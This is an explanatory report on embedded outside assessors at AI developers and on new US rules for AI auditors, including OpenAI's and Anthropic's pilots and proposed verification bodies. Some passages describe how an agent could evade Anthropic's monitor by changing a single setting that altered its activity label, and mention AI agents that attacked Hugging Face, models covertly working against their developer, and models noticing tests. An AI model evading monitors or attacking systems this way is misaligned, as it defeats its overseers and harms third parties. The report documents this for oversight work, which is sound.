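An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works on a developer's premises with access to its internal systems. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company was "unilaterally committing" to host such assessors. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that he offered them desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised "employee-like access" on September 12.

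OpenAI's first agreements, announced two months later, fell short of that promise. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that signed one of them, says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

### What outsiders can find from inside

METR tried embedded assessment at Anthropic in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. One was that the monitor covered only activity labeled as coming from a particular Anthropic product, so an agent could avoid it by changing a single setting that altered the label. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems. An evaluator who could only send questions to a finished model could not have found it.

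Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model also come too late to catch incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. Models can change a great deal during training, too. Charnock and colleagues cite research on OpenAI's o3, whose outputs included statements that it might be in a test 2% of the time at one point in training and more than 20% of the time later. An assessor with access to checkpoints, the saved versions of a model, can see when such a change began and look for the cause.

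Other industries have had inspectors on site for decades. At least two work full time at every American nuclear power plant, and bank examiners are always present at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. But those inspectors work for the government and have legal powers. Embedded assessors at AI companies are there by invitation, and the developer decides what they can access.

### Five conditions for a credible assessor

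Six days after Altman's pledge, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organizations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories set five conditions:

- Independence: the developer must not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it. No payment may depend on the findings, and the evaluator must keep full editorial control.
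- Variety: the developer should bring in several organizations with different expertise, and let them say publicly where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
- Openness: evaluators should publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access. The developer may redact material only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security or privacy. Evaluators should also be able to speak freely to the company's board.
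- Protection: the developer must not retaliate against an evaluator for unflattering findings, and the evaluator should be confident that its funding will continue after it publishes them.
- Access: evaluators should be able to use the same systems, data and offices as senior staff who do similar risk assessments, and talk to relevant employees one on one.

The signatories included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Joy Buolamwini, who led the *Gender Shades* audit. Leaders of Transluce and a METR staff member also signed, and both groups later reached agreements with OpenAI. These organizations have an interest in good terms for evaluators, though most of those terms would also benefit readers of their reports.

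Even with the ban on payments that depend on findings, an evaluator that wants another contract has a reason to go easy on the developer, which can pay a flat fee this year and hire someone more lenient next year. Pollution auditors in Gujarat had the same incentive when factories chose and paid them. The condition about continued funding is meant to remove this incentive, but the letter includes no proposal for who should provide the money.

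The Forum has also published AEF-1, a standard set of minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. METR, Transluce and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio were early adopters. If all evaluators describe their access under the same headings, readers can compare what different developers allowed, which is hard when every contract is private and written from scratch.

Access to a company is of little use to assessors unless they have a clear question to answer. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or disprove specific safety claims made by the developer, and publish the results. For example, an assessor can look for evidence against the claim that no model tried to get around its safeguards while staff were using it, whereas "our models are safe" is too vague to test.

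This approach makes it harder for a developer to reinterpret its promise after a bad result. But if the developer chooses the claims, it can leave out the most worrying subject. The August investigation of OpenAI had a similar problem, since its terms excluded most questions about the company's own conduct. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on a developer's decisions.

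### Four levels of assurance

An assessor who spent three weeks testing a model and one who spent two years inside the company can both report finding no serious problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show readers the difference. For each level, the table gives an example of what an auditor could conclude and what could still be wrong.

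| Level | Typical length | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Three weeks of tests gave no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to draw out, gaps between documents and practice, anything the company hides |
| 2: Moderate | Months | The company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release rules | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, secret training runs, long-running concealment |
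| 3: High | Several years | The company has had no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4: Very high | Continuous | The company has kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Completely new ways of cheating |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. At level 1, the auditor tests a model from outside and largely believes what the company says about the rest. At level 2, the auditor interviews staff in several departments, reads records of decisions and repeats some of the company's tests, but still assumes that the company isn't actively lying. A level 3 auditor can examine anything, including relevant internal communications, and someone other than the company pays the auditor. Level 4 adds tamper-evident records and surprise inspections for situations where the parties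 don't trust each other, such as checking a safety agreement between the United States and China.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought level 1 was already achievable and level 2 would be by mid-year. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, if serious investment began soon. Their very uncertain cost estimates were $300,000 to $600,000 for a level 1 audit, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. Some of the paper's many contributors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would gain from more demand for audits.

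An audit at level 1 or 2 can catch carelessness but is unlikely to catch fraud. That matters for reputation because a company could advertise a clean level 1 result to customers who assume the auditor checked much more. Auditors could prevent some of this confusion by stating the level at the top of every report.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models. All four concern how models behave during training and internal use, or how well OpenAI would notice bad behavior.

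| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records, and some researchers |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures OpenAI may have missed | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
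| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Goodfire | How training changes a model, and how to find and fix faults | The model's inner workings, analyzed with Goodfire's own software |

Reinforcement learning is training in which a model earns rewards for good results. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the chosen run, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR has also reached a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring.

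Apollo and Transluce have described their conditions in some detail. The next table draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), statements from Apollo that Mowshowitz quotes, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Term | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months, with a team of six | Six weeks, starting in early December |
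| Unreleased models | Selected models and checkpoints | At least one, but Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Employee interviews | Yes, but OpenAI must confirm what employees say before Apollo publishes it, unless Apollo can establish it independently | Not among the listed kinds of access |
| Redaction | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI may request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
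| Reporting the limits | Apollo may say what it could not assess and how redactions affected its conclusions | Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions |

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which supplies only computing power, devices and workspace. METR doesn't take funding from the leading developers either. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sets out the company's general policy of offering all outside assessors payment that never depends on the result. Some assessors decline it.

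Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, which might still want to buy it. But refusing so much money suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

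OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are sensible reasons to reject someone, but they are broad enough that OpenAI could also use them to reject an outspoken critic.

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first raises the matter with its contact at the company. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take concerns directly to the committee, which will receive the unredacted findings. Transluce does not say who decides if a dispute continues.

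### How the terms compare with the five conditions

OpenAI comes closest to meeting the condition on variety. It chose four organizations with different methods, and Mowshowitz, who criticizes the terms, calls all four good picks. But each studies a different question. If Transluce makes a mistake about OpenAI's tests, METR may not notice, because it will be looking at other evidence. Giving two teams the same question would tie up scarce evaluators, but it would show readers how much a conclusion depends on who reached it.

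Transluce has editorial control over its report, an improvement on OpenAI's earlier contracts. In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from agreements that required evaluators to get its written approval before publishing. The agreements also required anything an evaluator produced with an unreleased model to stay confidential until the model's release.

The new terms leave Transluce in much the same position with models that OpenAI never releases. This matters because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal research model. If Transluce found signs of similar behavior in such a model, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee but not the public, so customers, officials and investors would have nothing to react to. The committee could still press OpenAI to fix the problem, so the finding might make people safer without affecting OpenAI's reputation.

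The redaction terms are also broader than the Forum's signatories wanted. They would allow redaction only to protect specific interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property. Transluce's agreement allows it for any non-public information, which includes nearly everything an embedded assessor sees. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove something merely because it is unfavorable, but OpenAI may still remove the evidence behind a conclusion, and readers would then have to trust Apollo's judgment.

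Protection against retaliation is difficult to write into a contract. OpenAI doesn't pay Transluce a fee, so it can't retaliate by cutting one, but it can decide not to invite Transluce back. The two plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 and haven't settled the details, so they may be negotiating it while Transluce is deciding how harshly to write about the first.

### No Slack and a list of approved employees

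Critics object most to the limits on access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None can read Slack, the messaging system OpenAI's staff use. She asked readers to imagine being an employee who could discuss company business only with approved coworkers.

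At OpenAI, Apollo can talk to employees on a list approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That rule could deter the people Apollo most needs to hear from. An employee who thinks a manager ignored a warning is unlikely to want the company told about the conversation, especially after OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers in October.

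Interviews and messages are useful because they reveal things an assessor would not have known to ask about. Von Arx said employees "tell you what you're missing." Someone reading Slack might see an engineer complain that a monitor had been broken for a week. An assessor restricted to agreed documents would learn of the problem only if those documents mentioned it.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors could ask to speak to employees who weren't on the list and could request official statements about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

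There are good reasons for some of the limits. Slack contains personal information, gossip and commercial plans, and a company recovering from attacks on its own computers has reason to be careful about who reads it. Requiring confirmation of what employees say also protects readers from rumors. But OpenAI could protect personal information and secrets with narrower rules, such as letting assessors search only the channels where staff discuss safety tests and incidents. The confirmation rule also lets OpenAI keep an employee's accurate account out of the report if Apollo can't find other evidence for it.

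On the scale proposed by Brundage and colleagues, Transluce's six weeks seem closest to level 1, with a few features of level 2. Apollo's four months, with access to training data and some interviews, come closer to level 2. Access to internal communications belongs to level 3, which few people expected to be possible in 2026. So OpenAI can fairly say the critics want something new and difficult, but Altman's pledge of employee-like access led them to expect it.

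Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI's announcement looks like a retreat from that pledge. In it, OpenAI presented the pilots as a way to meet its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz still welcomes the pilots as valuable work that nobody forced OpenAI to allow.

### Whether reporting a refusal can replace access

Apollo has the right to publicly explain the limits on its work, which it calls "meta-transparency" and treats as an essential part of the agreement. If OpenAI won't show Apollo certain records or confirm an employee's account, Apollo can tell the public. Transluce will publish a list of its requests and OpenAI's answers.

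This right gives OpenAI a reason to grant access. Readers may suspect that a company that refuses has something to hide, so a company with nothing to hide would want to prove it by opening its records. If everyone reasoned this way, only companies with bad secrets would refuse, and refusing would damage them almost as much as revealing the secret.

In practice companies also refuse requests for innocent reasons. Suppose one request in five is for records that would embarrass the company, and the company refuses 90% of those requests. It also refuses 30% of the others, to protect trade secrets or security. A reader who learns of a refusal should then raise their estimate of the chance that the records are embarrassing from 20% to about 43%. The innocent explanation is still more likely, so a customer might reasonably keep buying the product.

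Outsiders also learn little from a refusal about how serious the hidden problem is. If Hugging Face had learned that OpenAI had declined to share some monitoring records, it still would not have known to expect an attack. And assessors can't report refusals for documents they never thought to request. The right to disclose a refusal is therefore useful alongside broad access, but a poor substitute for it.

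OpenAI would face more pressure if readers could compare developers. If METR reported that Anthropic had let it read safety discussions among staff and that OpenAI had refused, OpenAI could no longer argue that no developer could safely grant such access. Reports that follow a common standard such as AEF-1 would make these comparisons easier.

### More access and less freedom to publish

Developers want more control over what assessors publish when those assessors see more. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's report on the company's research speed, and OpenAI limited how much the August investigators could quote.

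This can weaken the effect on a developer's reputation. In the race models, a developer weighs the chance of a published bad verdict, which is the chance that the evaluator finds a fault multiplied by the chance that it can publish the finding. If an outside tester has a 30% chance of finding a serious fault and a 90% chance of being able to publish it, the developer faces a 27% chance of a bad report. An embedded assessor might have a 60% chance of finding the fault but only a 40% chance of being able to publish it, which makes the chance of a bad report 24%. The developer is then slightly less likely to face a bad report, even though the assessor is twice as likely to find the fault. If the assessor's chance of being able to publish rose to 60%, the chance of a bad report would rise to 36%.

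These numbers are invented and leave out the benefit of private findings. A developer that learns of a fault can fix it, as OpenAI has done after private reports from AISI. Embedded assessment may therefore make models safer even when it does little to slow a release through bad publicity. This works best with developers that want to find their faults.

Delays before publication involve a similar choice. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that on September 22 OpenAI set out four areas it wanted outsiders to assess and seven principles for how they should work. One principle is that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Researchers who find security flaws often give companies this time because publishing an unfixed flaw could help attackers. But if the assessor has to wait until after a model is on sale, customers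 will learn of the fault too late to hold back their orders. An assessor could avoid this by announcing that it had found a serious fault and withholding the details until the company had fixed it.

Developers also have a legal reason to limit what assessors record. Charnock and colleagues mention that an American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. OpenAI's lawyers have good reason to consider this risk, since California sued the company on the day it announced the pilots.

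One way Charnock and colleagues suggest reassuring nervous developers is an exit clause, which would let a developer withdraw from an assessment before the findings are published. This would be a mistake unless the assessor could at least announce that the developer had withdrawn and why. Otherwise a developer could stop any assessment that was going badly, just as bond issuers dropped rating agencies whose proposed grades they disliked.

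Their other recommendations are stronger. They want assessors to stay permanently, publish detailed reports at least every three months and keep editorial control. The developer would publish a plan for dealing with the assessors' recommendations and name a senior employee to answer for its response. Serious unresolved problems would go to the developer's board and, if that failed, to a government body. Assessors could use this route when they were unable to publish.

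Assessors permanently based at a developer may start to see things the way its staff do after working with them every day. To guard against this, Charnock et al. suggest regular reviews of the assessors' findings by colleagues who don't work at the developer. Rules on changing jobs can also help. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised, and OpenAI's protocols also provide for cooling-off periods.

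### Anthropic's arrangements with METR and Accenture

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't make all the relevant information public because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Assessors can examine that information and publish their reasoning and conclusions. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

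As described, METR's arrangement at Anthropic goes further than any of OpenAI's pilots. But "employee-like" is a broad term, and an employee who works on chemical weapons tests may see very little of how the company trains its models. The test will be whether METR can report, as Transluce plans to, which requests Anthropic turned down.

Accenture raises more doubts about independence. Its specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation.

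Anthropic will pay Accenture, although it says that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic deserves some credit for admitting the problem, but the developer still chooses and pays its evaluator, as bond issuers did with rating agencies. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI. A report that made those clients afraid of AI models could reduce that income, whoever paid for the report.

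Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's fees, which a small evaluator might not be. But size did not keep Arthur Andersen honest, and much would depend on whether Faculty's managers could lose their jobs or bonuses if Anthropic switched to another firm.

Anthropic's planned spending is large enough to allow other arrangements. Its $1 billion comes to $200 million a year, which would pay for 40 high-assurance audits if each cost $5 million a year. That is several times the number of leading developers. However, too few people can do the work. Anthropic could put some of the money into a fund to train evaluators and let someone else assign them, as in Gujarat. That would address its own objection to the way it pays Accenture.

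Anthropic's choice of evaluators brings in different views. Accenture knows how ordinary businesses use AI, SecureBio knows about biological threats, and METR specializes in models that act on their own. Hugging Face would add a company that has been the victim of another developer's agents. The criticism that evaluators all share one outlook applies less to this group than to METR alone.

### What other developers have allowed

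Google and Meta have so far given outsiders narrower internal access. In early 2026 both took part, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in the exercise described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one.

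In this exercise, METR assessed the companies rather than single products, and it designed the exercise to be repeated regularly. A developer therefore could not avoid assessment by keeping a dangerous model in-house, as it could with tests before a release. But METR could disclose a company's non-public information only with that company's approval, and it relied on the companies' answers for much of what it reported about their internal practices.

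Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have also publicly spoken in favor of embedding, according to the Forum's letter. Charnock and colleagues describe Musk's and Nadella's statements as general support, in contrast to the commitments from Amodei and Altman.

A developer can easily support the idea of embedded assessors, but hosting them takes staff time and risks an embarrassing report. A developer that refuses to take part avoids both. As long as embedding is voluntary, the most open companies may therefore get the bad publicity and lose customers to their rivals. Customers could reverse this by treating the lack of an outside assessment as a warning. If a hospital or bank bought AI models only from developers with a recent assessment, other developers would have a reason to let assessors in.

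## The White House accord and the new laws on AI auditors

A law can require every developer to undergo the same outside check, so the most open ones are no longer at a disadvantage. It can also give auditors the right to see records, make developers publish the results, and fine a developer even if none of its customers read the audit.

By early December 2026 the United States had a voluntary national agreement, several state laws and two federal proposals on outside checks of AI. None seems to require a developer to hold back a new model until an auditor approves it.

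### An accord with deadlines but no penalties

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House listed in December as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon were not among them. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

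- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that hears from all of these people and makes sure the company acts.

Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no legal duties, and a company that breaks it faces no penalty, but the text leaves room for later laws. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as largely settled.

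The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. The table is based on *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
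| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The deadlines are in an odd order, because each company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs any standards for the auditor to check. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so the board committee could meet in January with no audit to read. A company could keep every promise in the table before its auditor had examined anything.

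The dates make it easier to notice a broken promise. In January, reporters can ask each of the six companies which auditor it has hired, and a company with no answer will look bad. But if a company has hired a lenient auditor, reporters can't accuse it of breaking its word.

### Who counts as an external auditor

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't settle who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls it is assessing. Another might agree on a scope so narrow that it excludes the most serious risks, and customers might still take a favorable report as approval of the whole system.

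Avani Desai runs Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm that sells accredited AI assurance. A rule that favored accredited assessors would bring her company business. It could also shut out research groups such as METR that have found some of the most important faults so far. Desai concedes that neither technical evaluators nor traditional auditors are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

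The gap she describes is real, whatever her interest in it. Either a six-week pilot or a two-year investigation would satisfy the same line of the accord, and OpenAI has already counted its first pilots toward it. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, similarly complains that the accord lets companies decide how much oversight they get and what it covers.

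The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety. They could use those meetings to properly define what counts as an auditor. But if Congress later turned the accord into law, it might adopt standards that the companies had written for themselves.

### What the laws oblige developers to do

Several states have chosen to use independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems against set criteria. The table compares the main American laws and bills, as Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) describe them in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*.

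| Law or bill | Status | Duty to have an outside check | Who approves the auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Yearly audit of large frontier developers from 2028 | No body named |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | None | A state agency designates IVOs |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | None, but AI auditors must register by 2029 | The same agency keeps the register |
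| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed May 2026 | None; companies can volunteer for a pilot | The state consumer protection department picks up to five IVOs |
| FRONTIER AI Act (federal) | Introduced July 2026 | Assessment of very large frontier developers every six months | The Department of Commerce licenses IVOs |
| Great American AI Act (federal) | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Assessment of frontier models every six months | A federal AI standards center licenses IVOs |

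Illinois is the only one of these states that requires developers to be audited. California and New York had already passed laws requiring developers to disclose how they manage risks, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois act as a shift from developers' own accounts to independent verification. The act covers frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

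These developers must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks. Latham & Watkins calls the yearly check a compliance audit, which a company might pass by following weak rules. The auditor must be "competent" and "financially independent", but the developer still hires it. A firm whose only tie to the developer is the audit fee might count as independent, even though it would want the developer to hire it again the next year.

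Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, and the penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The larger sum is no more than 0.6% of a covered company's revenue. In the invented example used for the race models, a developer gained $60 million by releasing three months early, so a fine of this size would not have changed its decision.

The act could do more through publicity. It includes rules on what auditors may see and on how developers report, keep and publish the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). These rules make auditors more likely to find faults and customers more likely to hear about them. The effect will probably extend beyond Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states' similar laws now amount to a national standard, because developers offer the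 same models everywhere. Only Illinois adds the audit, but a developer could hardly limit an audit of its conduct to one state.

But a yearly audit is poorly timed to slow a particular release. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between a leading developer's models, so a company would release about six between audits, and most would have been on sale for months before the auditor reported. With the twice-yearly assessments in the FRONTIER AI Act, it would still release about three between checks. These audits are more likely to change how a company prepares its later models.

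California's two laws help customers decide which evaluators to believe. Under SB 813, organizations can become IVOs by showing "expertise, independence, and documented methods". This begins to address a problem that OpenAI's Lama Ahmad complained about in 2024, that nothing showed which evaluators were trustworthy. The registry under AB 1405 will have standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. But a developer can avoid both laws by having no outside evaluation.

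Two other states have been more tentative. Virginia has ordered a study of whether IVOs would be useful. A bill in Ohio would create a voluntary license and let each IVO choose which risks it assesses. An IVO could then advertise a state license even if it ran only the assessments that its clients find easiest to pass.

The European Union's 2025 code of practice links outside evaluation more closely to a release. Developers who sign its safety chapter promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models for severe risks, and to use the results in the assessment they make before putting a model on the market. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similarly safe or safer than one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call lasting 20 working days, and could not appoint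 any. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The exception for a failed search is reasonable while there are so few evaluators, but it could reward a developer for offering terms that good evaluators refuse. Signing the code is also voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. The code still has some force because companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act.

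### A fund between developers and evaluators

No American law now in force stops a developer from choosing and paying its own evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues propose a system that would prevent this. All four belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and Chowdhury also runs Humane Intelligence, a company that helps clients evaluate AI, so they could benefit from a law that funded more evaluations.

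Under their proposal, lawmakers would decide which uses of AI are risky enough to need an independent check. An oversight body would license IVOs for particular kinds of work, review a sample of their evaluations and withdraw licenses from those that did poor work. It would not evaluate any AI systems itself. An evaluation would then go through these steps:

1. The company pays a compulsory fee into a shared fund, with larger or more complex cases costing more.
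2. Licensed IVOs bid for the job by submitting a plan. It names the version of the system, its intended use, the tests and the evidence they will need.
3. The fund's administrator picks an IVO and pays it. The company can object to a conflict of interest or a lack of expertise, but it can't pick an evaluator itself.
4. The IVO carries out its plan. If the company doesn't want to hand over some of the evidence, it has to suggest an alternative. An arbitrator settles any dispute, and the decision is binding.
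5. The IVO reports what passed, what failed and what it could not judge.
6. The company fixes the faults or disputes the findings. The IVO tests the repairs, and a separate panel of evaluators reviews technical disputes.

The first three steps would remove the main incentive for leniency that corrupted mortgage ratings, because the company would no longer award the next contract. The fund would pay for finished stages of work, with nothing extra for a favorable report or for finding more faults, which avoids the problem that bounties caused in Bova's model.

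Parts of the system already exist elsewhere. Public companies in the United States pay fees that support the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron to supervise auditors. Drug companies have helped pay for the government's review of their products since 1992. Kalkar and colleagues want the fee to be compulsory because voluntary funds depend on the goodwill of those who pay. For example, Meta put an initial $130 million into a trust for the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions on users' posts, but the board still relies on Meta to add money.

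Under OpenAI's agreement with Transluce, people on OpenAI's side decide appeals about access. Binding arbitration would let an outside arbitrator order the company to produce records.

Some evidence might still be missing, because it doesn't exist or because the developer defies the arbitrator. The IVO could then report "insufficient evidence", so buyers would not need to guess what the missing records contained. A hospital that buys only AI systems with a favorable evaluation would turn the product down whether the IVO had found a fault or had been unable to look for one. The developer would gain nothing by hiding the records unless revealing them would hurt it more than losing the sale.

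Different readers would see different amounts of the report. The company and the oversight body would see all of it, as would a regulator or court if the company had to correct something. A business using the product would see the findings relevant to its own use, but not the developer's trade secrets. The public would get a short statement of what the IVO examined, the overall result and its limits. Restricting access this way should make developers more willing to open their records, but it also weakens public pressure. Customers and reporters would have only a summary, and they would have to trust the oversight body to notice if it was too favorable.

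Speed could be a more serious problem. If bidding took one month, testing two and the company's response one, the process would take four months, and a developer that released a model every two months would have released two more by the end. Kalkar and colleagues want IVOs to reassess a system when its underlying model changes, so the evaluators would always be behind. Lawmakers could instead require developers to wait for the findings before releasing a model. That would slow the race directly, but Kalkar and colleagues don't propose it as a general rule. They treat an IVO's findings as evidence and leave regulators, courts, insurers and buyers to decide how to act on them.

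Most of the bodies in the plan don't exist yet, but some parts could start before others. Illinois, for example, could assign auditors to developers without waiting for a national fund, although assignment alone might achieve less than Gujarat's full set of changes did.

### Catastrophes and everyday harm

Kalkar and colleagues also criticize the scope of the current schemes. The Illinois law and both federal proposals cover catastrophic risks from the most powerful models and largely leave out how businesses and public agencies use AI. The same model might draft emails in one office and screen job applicants in another. Only the second use may need an independent check, and an audit of the model's developer might never cover it.

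Deployers, the organizations that use AI built by others, often can't check it themselves. Michigan's auditor general tried to audit the computer system that the state's unemployment agency had bought from FAST Enterprises. The agency depended on the company for the data and did not supply it completely or on time. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want the law to require developers to share information with IVOs that evaluate a product in use.

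They are particularly critical of a draft bill that Anthropic offered to members of Congress. The bill would let the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of catastrophe from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model out of control. A catastrophe would mean at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. This narrow trigger gives officials less power to misuse. But it might not have covered an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, which was alarming though far less destructive.

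There is still a good case for starting with catastrophes. A company whose hiring software rejects good applicants may eventually notice, and rejected applicants can sue. PIRG's tests got faulty toys removed from stores, though no law required an audit. Reputation works much less well for rare disasters. If there are too few auditors to check everything, they can do more good where customers and courts offer the least protection. Connecticut's pilot tests the other approach. It covers AI systems in use, and the state sets the standards for harm.

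### Capture, checklists and scarce auditors

Mandatory audits are popular. In a Quinnipiac University poll that Kalkar and colleagues cite, 86% of Americans favored compulsory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if they slowed AI development. A mandate would also let customers compare every large developer's results.

But compulsory audits create demand for audit reports, accurate or not, as they did in Gujarat before the experiment. Kalkar and colleagues warn that evaluations may become quick checklists, which are cheaper to complete and easier to defend in court than an open-ended search for new dangers.

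They suggest some protection against this. The oversight body would inspect evaluators' actual work, and training bodies would slip simulated cases into an evaluator's ordinary workload to test their skills without their knowledge. An IVO would also have to admit when no reliable method existed for answering a question. These checks only work if the overseers know more than the evaluators about what a good evaluation looks like, which may not be true for several years.

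AI auditors are scarce. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, evaluators say that work in their field comes through reputation and personal contacts, and that large companies call one of a handful of well-known names. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, says clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". Six of the world's largest technology companies have to hire auditors by the same date in December. Some will probably turn to general consulting or accounting firms and let them learn on the job.

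Illinois avoids part of this rush by waiting until 2028 to require audits, which gives evaluators time to train staff. But in the year and a half after the signing, developers will release many models without a compulsory audit. Lawmakers could shorten such a delay by starting with checks that ordinary auditors can already do, such as confirming that a company ran the tests it reported.

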